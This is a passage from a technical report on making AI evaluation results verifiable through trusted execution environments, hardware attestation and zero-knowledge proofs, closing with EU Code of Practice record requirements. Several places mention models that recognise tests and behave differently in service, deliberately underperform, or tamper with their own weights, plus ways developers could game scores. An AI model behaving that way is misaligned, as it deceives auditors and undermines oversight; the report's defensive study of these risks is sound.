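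A test may also have leaked before the audit. The TEE keeps the requests secret from the moment the auditor uploads them, but it can't show that the model never saw them in training. All three benchmarks in the Cambridge experiment had been public for some time. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. To rule this out, an auditor needs requests that no model has ever processed. Once the auditor has sent them through an ordinary API, it can no longer be sure that they are secret.

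Even with a new test, the model may behave differently when the input looks like a test. The MMLU prompts in the Cambridge experiment contain an instruction in capital letters to answer only A, B, C or D, which few customers would write. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could recognise a test, appear harmless, and act differently in service. Comparing digests can't reveal this, because the weights are the same in both places. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that underperform on purpose as one reason current audits fail, but none of their protocols would detect one. A regulator who collected enough of the third protocol's signed answers from users could later compare the model's behaviour in service with its audit score.

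### After an update

After any update to the weights, the TEE will not serve the new model under the old score. This protects readers from seeing, for example, a March score on a June model. But a developer that has just fixed a dangerous fault must either keep serving the faulty model or serve the fixed one without a score until the auditor is available.

Repeating the audit takes little computation, but the auditor has to take part each time. The auditor could automate its part with a program that sends the test to any TEE with the approved measurements. The program would have to count and report the runs, or the developer could again make twenty attempts unnoticed.

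A new system prompt causes the opposite problem because it doesn't change the model digest. A user could detect the new prompt only if the provider included it in the measured software image.

### Trials with outside evaluators

The Cambridge experiment used a public model and public tests, so no real secrets were at stake. The same was true of an earlier trial in 2024 by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how they ran GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset inside a GPU-equipped TEE on Microsoft's cloud. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The transfers and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest writing and approving the code.

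The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. That August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that two outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a TEE on Google's cloud. One was AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, which used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's software coordinated the tests. According to its *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't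 see the prompts or the answers.

The answers need protection too, because a model can repeat or paraphrase its input. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* shows that a TEE alone doesn't prevent this leak. In the AVERI test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers, so the evaluator could read the transcripts. The Cambridge design doesn't allow this because it gives the evaluator only a single score.

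The evaluators also had to know that Google's software wouldn't send their prompts out of the TEE. The TEE runs code only after both sides have approved it, but a developer's code may contain trade secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list would contain basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can use a network.

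The trial didn't fully achieve this. Gemini relies on proprietary components that the project couldn't replace with open ones, so nobody could inspect all the code or check it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders can't rebuild the TEE's operating system to confirm its measurement, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

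These concessions matter because AVERI was protecting its prompts from Google, which in this trial owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation. The usual argument for a TEE is that the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against a customer. Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, and the arrangement was probably still much safer than a promise not to log the prompts, but AVERI had to trust Google more than a TEE is designed to require.

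The trial is less useful than the Cambridge design as a source of evaluation records. Its purpose was secrecy, and although AVERI learned how the model answered, *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores. It also describes no public ledger entry and no comparison between the weights in the TEE and those that serve customers. Customers therefore cannot use the trial to check Gemini's refusal rate.

Trask, Messing and colleagues also speculate that a TEE could catch an advanced model that tampers with its own weights or the test software, because the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would require software that keeps taking measurements during the test, since a measurement taken at start-up doesn't reflect later changes in memory.

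A smaller trial is relevant to models that recognise when they are being tested. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find hidden risks, and Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to have this access. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since tried this inside a TEE. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs, with a tool that copies out the model's internal activations as it runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the TEE.

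The protection slowed this kind of test by about 33 percent, compared with 7 percent when GLM-5.1 ran normally. Almost all of the difference arose because the tool makes the processor send instructions to the GPUs one at a time over an encrypted link. A model more than 90 times the size of the Cambridge one ran at a tolerable speed with its internals open to inspection. The trial measured only whether such tests are practical, so it's still unclear whether an auditor could use the activations to tell that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test. The activations also carry far more information than a score, so the developer has to limit and monitor what the auditor takes out of the TEE. Pour Demain's design includes controls for this.

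Trask, Messing and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computation and are now the greater obstacle. Each new pair of organisations currently has to negotiate both for itself. NIST has begun working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

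## PAL*M: attesting evaluations of language models on confidential GPUs

Remote attestation normally identifies the software on a machine, and the reader has to work out what that software did with a particular model and test. Property attestation is meant to establish a relation between inputs and outputs, such as "this model scored 470 out of 500 on this test set". A machine performs a defined operation, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the digests along with the operation's name. Sadeghi and Stüble proposed the general idea for ordinary computers in 2004.

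Attestable Audits already binds a score to a model and a test, but it runs on a processor enclave that is too slow for large models. _PAL*M_ (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests evaluations of language models that run on a graphics chip (GPU) with built-in protection.

### Laminator and its small classifiers

PAL*M's design grew out of *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system by some of the same researchers. Developers often describe their models in short documents called model cards, which readers have to take on trust. *Laminator* aims to make the entries checkable. A small program called a measurer runs inside an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE that protects a single application. To attest accuracy, the measurer loads the model and the test set and computes the accuracy, and the hardware signs that number together with digests of both files. The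 reader's software keeps a list of which enclave may attest which property, so an enclave approved for describing datasets can't issue accuracy figures.

The models were small classifiers. The largest had 14.7 million parameters and sorted photographs of faces into young and old. Attesting a model's accuracy added at most 0.35 percent to the running time. Attesting a single prediction added between 39 and 3,955 percent, because a hardware signature takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model made a prediction in less than one millisecond.

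Duddu and colleagues reduced this overhead by attesting a signing key once and then signing each prediction in software. Their table lists the remaining overhead as 0.17 to 1.17 percent, and Asokan repeats those figures in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*. The figures seem to be ratios mislabelled as percentages, because in the worst case signing added 0.88 milliseconds to a task that took 0.75 milliseconds, an overhead of 117 percent.

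An SGX enclave can't use a GPU, so Laminator was impractical for language models. PAL*M, published in January 2026, instead uses an Intel TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU attached.

### What an evaluation proof contains

Chantasantitam and colleagues define a separate proof for each kind of operation, from preparing a dataset to answering a chat message. The proof for an evaluation contains digests of the model, the tokenizer, the test set and the resulting score, plus an attestation token from the GPU. The proof covers the rest of the evaluation record indirectly or not at all.

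| Part of the evaluation record | Where the proof covers it |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, test set, score | A digest of each |
| Test code | The measurement of the virtual machine's software |
| Judge model and labelling rule | That measurement, if they are part of the software |
| Temperature and system prompt | That measurement, if the software fixes them |
| Transcripts | Nowhere |

An evaluation's settings can therefore go unrecorded. If the test program has a fixed temperature of 0.7, a reader who knows the program also knows the temperature. But if the program accepts the temperature as an option, the developer could run the refusal test at 0.7 and again at zero, and the defined digests would not show which temperature each run used. The proofs for training and fine-tuning do include a digest of the configuration, so the omission would be easy to fix. Asokan's slides add such a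 digest to the proof for chat sessions but not to the one for evaluations.

The definition allows only one model, so an evaluator who wants to change judge models between tests would also have to add the judge's digest as an input.

### From the digests to a signed quote

The signed result is called a quote, and the hardware produces it in six steps.

1. An initiator, who may be the developer or an auditor, requests an operation and supplies a challenge and the inputs.
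2. The virtual machine loads the model, tokenizer and test set into protected memory, hashes them, runs the test and hashes the score.
3. It puts the operation, the challenge and the digests into a field called REPORTDATA.
4. Intel's TDX module adds measurements of the virtual machine's software and of itself. The processor then computes an authentication code over everything, using a key that no software can read.
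5. The host computer passes this report to a special Intel enclave, which checks the code and signs the quote.
6. The initiator gives the quote to readers, who check the signature and compare the contents with Reference Values.

The authentication code is needed because the host, which the developer may control, carries the report between steps 4 and 5. If the host changed the digest of the score, Intel's enclave would not sign the report. REPORTDATA holds only 64 bytes, enough for two SHA-256 digests, so in practice the virtual machine has to hash the whole list and the initiator has to supply the list separately.

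Readers don't take part in the run, so they can't each choose a fresh challenge. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend using a timestamp instead, but the developer could still do twenty runs and report only the best one. As with AIR receipts, a digest of the SCITT receipt for a registered test plan would be a better challenge.

### The GPU's own attestation

Intel's measurements don't cover the GPU, which does most of the model's calculations. If the developer attached an unprotected GPU, the host could read or alter those calculations. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how an H100 GPU shows that it is genuine and protected. NVIDIA publishes few details, so they intercepted traffic between the chip and its driver.

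NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip. At start-up the chip combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report of 64 measurement records. Software in the virtual machine follows a chain of certificates from that key to NVIDIA, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's Reference Values. The chip and the driver also establish a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that protect data travelling between them.

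The GPU's token contains no information about the model, so the virtual machine has to hash the model. Relying on the token also requires a lot of trust in NVIDIA, which makes the chip, certifies it and supplies the known-good values used to check it. In the prototype, NVIDIA also runs the service that checks the token.

Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in the link between processor and GPU. The contents of control commands are encrypted, but the markers showing their place in the queue are not. A hostile host could therefore reorder, repeat or drop commands, which the researchers think may partly undermine the integrity of a computation. They couldn't assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because much of NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

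### Hashing a test set in any order

A small test set fits in protected memory, where the virtual machine can hash it once and use the same copy throughout. Datasets for language models can be hundreds of gigabytes, so common software keeps them on disk and reads records as needed, often in random order. The developer controls the disk and could swap records after they are hashed but before they are used in the test.

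The virtual machine must therefore hash each record as it uses it. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every reading order, so nobody could publish a Reference Value for it. PAL*M uses a multiset hash, a 2003 invention that turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^M_b, calculated modulo a large prime q

Here M is the collection of records, the product runs over each distinct record b, M_b is the number of times b occurs, and h(b) is the record's hash, treated as a number. "Modulo q" means taking the remainder after division by q. The virtual machine needs to store only the running product, and the order of multiplication doesn't affect the result.

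Take three records, A, B and C, and a toy prime of 101. The prototype's prime has 2,048 bits. The virtual machine hashes each record together with its index, its position in the dataset:

```
h(A,1) = 17     h(B,2) = 45     h(C,3) = 8

Order 1, 2, 3:            17 × 45 × 8  = 6120      remainder 60
Order 3, 1, 2:            8 × 17 × 45  = 6120      remainder 60
B altered, new hash 46:   17 × 46 × 8  = 6256      remainder 95
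```

The index lets the virtual machine detect when a disk returns genuine records in the wrong places. Suppose the machine requests record 1 and gets C, then requests record 3 and gets A. Without the index, it would multiply the hashes of A, B and C as before and get the same remainder. With the index, it computes h(C,1) and h(A,3), which are unrelated to the earlier values. If the new hashes are 90 and 29, the product is 90 × 45 × 29 = 117,450, and the remainder is 88 instead of 60.

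Reordering matters most in training, where it can influence what the model learns. In an evaluation, it wouldn't change a simple count of refusals, but it could change the score on a test that uses its first few records as worked examples or keeps the answer key in a separate file.

The method requires the program to read every record exactly once, so a test that repeats each request five times would have to fetch the request once and keep it. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a hash tree for tests that use only part of a dataset. The multiset hash differs from the ordinary digest that a test set's owner would probably publish. A further "binding" proof connects the two by having the virtual machine compute both from the same data.

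### What the proofs cost

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested three open models on a server with one H100. They used MMLU, a German–English translation test, and questions from CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts. The table shows what share of the total running time the proof took.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Phi-4-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, data in memory | 2.46% | 0.93% | 1.38% |
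| MMLU, data on disk | 11.24% | 7.69% | 10.28% |
| Translation, data on disk | 0.50% | 0.17% | 0.31% |
| One answer | 66.43% | 45.52% | 55.26% |
| Chat session of 50 questions | 11.39% | 3.77% | 6.69% |

According to the paper's abstract, the overhead for common operations is below 11 percent. Two of the Llama results are slightly above that, and single answers, which Chantasantitam and colleagues consider an uncommon case, are far above it. The paper's percentages are also smaller than the increase over the time without a proof, which is the more usual measure. Measured that way, Llama's MMLU run from disk took about 12.6 percent longer and its chat session 12.8 percent longer. A single answer took 43.3 seconds with a proof and 14.5 without, or about three times as long.

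Most of the extra time for a single answer must come from hashing the model. Llama's weights are 15 gigabytes, and hashing took about 27 seconds for one question and 28 for a session of fifty. When the data is on disk, the multiset hash adds about 2.3 milliseconds per record. That is noticeable when a model answers an MMLU question in 40 milliseconds, but not when it spends more than two seconds on a translation. In one experiment, an elliptic-curve version of the hash reduced the hashing overhead by 47 percent.

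At these rates, a proof for the 500 harmful requests would add about half a minute with the same Llama model. Hashing a 700-gigabyte model would take about 21 minutes, or less if several processors shared the work. Even 21 minutes is practical for an occasional safety test.

These figures leave out the slowdown from the protection itself, because the comparison runs also used TDX. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by researchers at the vendor Confidential.ai, measured that slowdown by running the same workloads with and without protection on newer B200 GPUs. Well-configured software lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed. Standard software lost 30 to 40 percent in some configurations, largely because with protection on it had to wait for each small data transfer between the GPU and CPU.

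The loss was also smaller for longer answers. On eight GPUs, it was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens. The loss comes mainly from processing the request, and a long answer spreads it over more output. A multiple-choice test with one-letter answers would probably have a loss near the high end, at least for a model that needs several GPUs.

### What the formal verification covers

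Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The attacker in their model controls the host, the disk and the network. Tamarin confirmed that this attacker can't learn the signing keys, forge a quote, or make a reader accept an output that didn't come from the stated operation and inputs.

The model is simpler than the real system in ways that matter for an evaluation:

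- It represents the test as an abstract function, so it can't reveal a mistake in the code that counts refusals.
- It treats the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit, so it doesn't cover a host that swaps the GPU.
- It always reads records from disk in the order 1, 2, 3. A separate proof by hand deals with other orders. It shows that anyone who could substitute a record unnoticed could also find two different collections with the same multiset hash.
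- It assumes that a digest hides a private output, which is true of a refusal score only if the developer adds a salt.

PAL*M's threat model and experiments exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the GPU. This is a serious gap if the developer owns the machine. Asokan also warns that the guarantees become uncertain if someone attacks the software while it is running.

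The experiments used one GPU, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The prototype's H100 has 94 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 47 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, leaving no memory for processing requests. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest compressing models that don't fit, but the score would then apply to the compressed model, not the original.

Using several H100s wouldn't be a simple fix. The direct links between them are unprotected, so data has to take a slower, secure route through the host (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). The next generation of chips encrypts those links, and the GLM-5.1 trial used eight protected GPUs. Larger evaluation proofs therefore look feasible, but someone would have to extend the software to collect and check an attestation token from every GPU.

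### Chaining proofs from fine-tuning to service

Every proof identifies its inputs and outputs by digest, so a reader can connect two proofs when the output of one is an input of the other. Suppose the developer fine-tunes an existing model, runs the refusal test on the result and then offers it to customers:

```
Fine-tuning   base model 4a06...e1, training data  ->  model 9f2c...41
Evaluation    model 9f2c...41, 500 requests        ->  470 refusals
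Service       model 9f2c...41, customer's question ->  answer
```

A customer with all three proofs can confirm that the model that answered the question is the one that scored 470, and can see which base model it came from. The tokenizer's digest should also match between the evaluation and the service.

Another proof can link a compressed or newly fine-tuned copy to the tested model. But as with Attestable Audits, customers should accept a score only if the evaluation proof contains the digest of the model now in service.

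Asokan describes how a developer may break the chain of attestations by attesting to the make-up of a raw dataset, then training on a cleaned version with a different digest. A preprocessing proof can connect the two versions. For data on disk, this proof took up 38 percent of the running time in the experiments, but the developer needs it only once per dataset.

The service link could require the most computation because customers ask so many questions. Hashing 15 gigabytes of weights for each answer would be impractical. A proof for a whole chat session spreads that work over many answers, and its digest of the conversation makes it harder for the provider to pick out one favourable answer. Laminator's method of attesting a signing key once would presumably work here, provided the weights stay in protected memory.

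### Atlas, a log of pipeline steps

A chain contains only the proofs that the developer chooses to show. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that puts its records in an append-only log built on Rekor, the log software behind Sigstore. After each step in a model's production, such as preparing data or fine-tuning, software in a TEE signs a record containing the digests of all the step's inputs and outputs. The record also contains the digests of the earlier records for those inputs, so a reader can trace the model back step by step.

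Chantasantitam and colleagues see Atlas as the work most similar to theirs, but its claims are of a different kind. An Atlas record shows that an approved step took certain files and produced others, while an evaluation proof in PAL*M is defined to mean that the score came from testing this model on this test set. The difference may matter less in practice than it sounds, because both systems rely on someone having checked what the approved test program does.

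The technical differences seem more important for evaluations. Atlas doesn't attest the GPU, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave that for future work. It also hashes whole files, and Chantasantitam and colleagues object that someone could change a record on disk after the file is hashed but before the record is used. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two models, BERT and a model that ranks search results. In these preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 percent to the training time. They list evaluation as a stage that Atlas can cover but report no results for it.

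Atlas has the advantage of a log, whereas in PAL*M the initiator can choose to publish a quote or discard it. A developer could combine the two by registering every quote in a log like Atlas's, but readers would still have to insist on a test plan registered before each run.

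## Zero-knowledge proofs of a benchmark score

Attested evaluations depend on a chip maker's keys, and anyone who extracts one of those keys can forge evidence. A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a developer show, without relying on a chip maker or revealing the weights, that a model with a particular weight digest gives a particular output for a particular input. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software, even years later.

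South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, extended this from single answers to benchmark scores. Some of them work at EZKL, which makes the open-source toolkit they used.

### A model as a list of equations

Take a toy model with two secret weights, w1 and w2, that receives two numbers and returns their weighted sum. If the weights are 3 and 5 and the input is (2, 4), the calculation looks like this:

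```
a = w1 × 2                    a = 6
b = w2 × 4                    b = 20
y = a + b                     y = 26
digest = HASH(w1, w2)
```

Such a list of equations is called a circuit, and each equation is a constraint. The input, the output 26 and the digest are public. The developer has to show that it knows values of w1, w2, a and b that satisfy every constraint, but it can't publish them because they include the weights.

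It instead encodes the hidden values in polynomials, built so that all the constraints hold only if two of the polynomials are identical. It commits to the polynomials, much as publishing a digest commits someone to a file, and then reveals their values at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points. If the degree is about a million (2²⁰) and there are 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false claim has about a 2⁻¹⁰⁴ chance of passing. A hash of the commitments determines the point, so the developer can't pick one where the two polynomials happen to agree. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep the revealed values from exposing the weights. Cryptographers call this kind of proof a zkSNARK if it is also short and requires no exchange of messages with the reader.

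### From 500 answers to one score

Suppose the model must answer each request in the refusal test with one token (a word or part of a word), "yes" if it would help and "no" if it wouldn't. The method has four steps.

1. The developer saves the model in ONNX, a standard file format, and the toolkit converts each operation into constraints. This involves rounding the model's numbers.
2. The toolkit creates a large proving key, which the developer uses to make proofs, and a small verification key, which it publishes.
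3. The model answers the 500 requests in the usual way. For each one, the developer saves the input, the output and the weight digest, then computes a proof from them with the proving key and the secret weights.
4. The developer combines the 500 proofs into evidence for the score of 470.

South and colleagues describe three ways to do the last step.

| How the developer combines the proofs | What readers learn | Extra work |
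|---|---|---|
| Publishes all 500 in a bundle | Every answer, and the score by counting | Almost none |
| Makes one further proof that all 500 are valid, and lists the answers | Every answer | A large additional circuit |
| Makes one further proof that also computes the score | Only the score | A large circuit, written for this test, whose scoring code someone must check |

The bundle seems best for an evaluation record because readers can look for patterns that the total score hides, such as a face recognition system that works much better on white men than on other people. But competitors could use the answers to train a copycat model. The single proof with all the answers has the same drawback and costs more, so it makes sense mainly for a blockchain, where storage is expensive. The score-only proof protects the developer's answers, but nobody can examine the errors.

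None of the three completely hides the model. The proof system reveals its general architecture, though not its weights.

### Predict, then prove

Proving an answer takes much longer than producing it, so the service would be unusable if customers had to wait for the proof. South and colleagues propose that the provider answer immediately, save the inputs to the proof, and prove the answer later. They call this "predict, then prove".

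The provider only has to prove the answers that are challenged. A customer who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the model with the published digest gives that answer to that question. Random challenges also work, because the provider doesn't know in advance which answers it will have to prove. If it secretly uses a cheaper model that gives a different answer to one question in five, ten random challenges would expose it with a probability of about 89 percent.

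The delay weakens the guarantee slightly, because a later proof shows only that the provider has a model that can produce the answer. A cheaper model may have produced the same answer at the time. This is unlikely for long texts but would happen often for "yes" or "no" answers.

To compensate users who pay for challenges, South and colleagues suggest a reward of c/p for each failed challenge, where c is the cost of a challenge and p is the share of answers the user challenges. If a proof costs 10 cents and the user challenges one answer in a hundred, the reward is $10. They say this covers the user's costs in expectation, but that is true only if at least one challenge in a hundred fails, and a user who challenges an honest provider loses money.

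### 386 hours for 500 tokens

The largest language model in the 2024 study was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters, about 1/500 the size of the smallest GPT-2. Proving a single inference took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte proving key, while checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. Each inference produces one token, so proving 500 one-token answers in sequence would take about 386 hours. The developer could prove them in parallel, but each machine would need enough memory to hold the key. South and colleagues found that memory was the main limit on model size. Proving one answer from a small image classifier took 3.1 seconds, so 500 answers would take about 26 minutes.

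Later systems could produce proofs for larger models. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model layer by layer, and reports that EZKL ran out of memory on a 64-gigabyte machine when the layers became wider than 512 numbers. Two other systems handled models with billions of parameters. According to *DiFR* (2025), a general-purpose compiler took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, and zkLLM, a system designed for language models, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds on the 7-billion-parameter model.

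Two systems published in November 2026 are far faster. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic and university collaborators developed and tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard dispute. The other system, Sable, comes from the company MoonMath.ai, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compares the two. The FlashProve timings below are from *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), and its running costs are from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

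| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Graphics chip | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| Proving time | 221–226 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for one request of 4,096 tokens |
| Cost relative to running the model | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
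| Size of one proof | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What one proof covers | By default, one token | The whole reply |
| 500 requests | About 1.3 hours | About 13 hours, or $32 |

FlashProve could therefore prove the 500 one-token answers in 1.3 hours, for a model 1.6 million times the size of the one that would have needed 386 hours. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that would cost about $4. Committing to the weights would take another 39 minutes, but only once. The auditor would download 9.4 gigabytes of proofs and need about 2.4 hours to check them one at a time. If each of the roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in the full MMLU fits into 1,024 tokens, proving all the answers would take about 36 hours and cost about $110.

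An ordinary refusal test with written answers takes much more computation. Solberg explains that FlashProve's default proof checks only that one token is the model's most likely next token. If each of the 500 answers had 200 tokens, the developer would need 100,000 proofs, which would take one H100 about 11 days. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply at once, but by a looser criterion. Sable proves every token, but about 20,000 of its proofs would be enough to reveal the weights, so Solberg intends it for open-weight models.

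The developer could save most of this cost by borrowing from the challenge method. It would publish the root of a hash tree of all 500 transcripts, and the auditor would then pick 20 at random for the developer to prove. With Sable, 20 proofs would take half an hour and cost about $1.30. As in the earlier hash-tree example, a sample of 20 would probably catch a developer that had faked 50 of the answers.

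Proving will probably keep getting faster. According to Anthropic, the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026). FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds when it works on a full batch. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. The length limit is also rising. Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August, gives its limit as 16,000 tokens, though noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls its results "alpha".

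### What readers still have to trust

South and colleagues say their goal is to remove the need to trust the model provider. A proof removes that need when the question is whether a given set of weights produces a given output, but not for several other questions.

EZKL's keys depend on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew those numbers could forge proofs. To prevent this, many people contributed to the parameters in turn, and the result is secure if at least one of them destroyed their share. This is a fairly mild assumption, and newer systems avoid it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system without a trusted set-up, and FlashProve and Sable use hash functions, which involve no such secret.

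Software errors are a more realistic concern. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system. The program that creates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't make a correct checking program accept a false answer, but it could leak the weights.

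Rounding is the biggest problem for evaluation records. Models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, whose results can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of requests processed together. FlashProve and Sable therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely token as the original in 86.3 percent of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit original in 6.8 percent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. At such rates, a whole-number version and its original would almost never produce the same 200-token answer.

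The whole-number version may still score close to the original. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU and 1.7 on a set of school maths problems. Solberg doesn't report refusal rates, and FlashProve's developers ran no benchmark of this kind. A proved score applies to the whole-number version, whose weight digest won't match 9f2c...41. Unless the developer serves that version to customers, the same difficulty arises as with the compressed model in Attestable Audits, and an honest provider would fail many challenges.

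*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, is an attempt to prove what the provider actually runs. The provider records the calculation as it happens and later proves randomly chosen parts of it, allowing for small rounding differences. The provider also commits to its hidden system prompt, which South and colleagues' method doesn't cover. So far Song has proved responses only from small models, including one with 600 million parameters, for which the proof took about 450 seconds.

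The trade-off is that, at the default settings, a provider can replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. That would make a refusal test unreliable, because the opening words often decide whether the model refuses. A developer could insert "I can't help with that" at the start and let the model continue, and most models would probably go on refusing. Song's strictest listed setting lowers the limit to 10 percent and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6, but it still allows 19 inserted tokens in a 200-token answer.

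A developer can also use random sampling to inflate a score. FlashProve doesn't check the sampling. Sable checks it by computing each random choice from a seed, so the same seed always gives the same answer. But a developer that may choose the seed can try twenty and publish the best score. The auditor should supply the seed, or the developer could derive it from the SCITT receipt for a registered test plan. This problem disappears if the model always picks the most likely token, because every run of the same test on the same model then gives the same score.

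A proof also can't show that the test was good. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model on a public benchmark, prove its excellent score, and then serve that same model even though it is poor. Keeping the test secret doesn't solve this, because the developer must see the requests to compute the proofs and can then train its next model on them.

Most refusal tests need a judge model to label the answers. The developer can publish the answers and let readers label them, or prove the judge's calculations as well. Proving the judge's calculations roughly doubles the work if the judge is as large as the tested model. If the developer rents the judge from another company, only that company can produce the proofs.

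### Proofs compared with hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is best suited to a very large closed model and a secret test. A model with 744 billion parameters ran about 7 percent slower than normal on protected GPUs, while proofs multiply the computation by 40 or more. With attestation, the model can use its usual number formats, write long answers and sample at random. The auditor can also hide the requests from the developer, which a proof can't do. But readers have to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine.

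A proof is most useful when a developer tests its model in its own data centre and readers don't trust it with the hardware. The developer can use any chip, whereas Song points out that attestation ties a provider to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Attestation also depends on a signing key, and if that key leaks, readers may have to doubt every old record signed with it. A hash-based proof has no signing key to steal and remains convincing as long as its hash function is secure. Anthropic expects FlashProve's hash function to withstand quantum computers.

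For most safety tests of closed models, hardware is more practical than proofs today, mainly because of answer length. Of the two new systems, only FlashProve protects the weights, and its limit of 1,024 tokens is too short for models that reason at length before answering. Proofs are already practical for multiple-choice tests if the developer is willing to test and serve a whole-number version of its model.

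## What laws and auditors ask of evaluation records

Developers could adopt most of these methods today, but hardly anyone refuses a score without a signature or proof. A regulator could require them. The most detailed public rules on evaluation records are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the Commission's list of signatories.

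### What the EU Code requires developers to record

The safety and security chapter (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. A developer must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. Suppose the 500 harmful requests concern chemical weapons, one of the risks every signatory must assess. The report would then cover the parts of the evaluation record as follows.

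| Part of the evaluation record | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| Weights | A description of the versions on the market, but no digest |
| Tokenizer | No specific entry |
| System prompt | The system prompt the developer intends for the model |
| Sampling settings | A general description of how the developer ran the test |
| Test code | A description of how the developer scored the test |
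| Test set | A description of the tests and tasks |
| Transcripts | At least five random examples from each relevant test |
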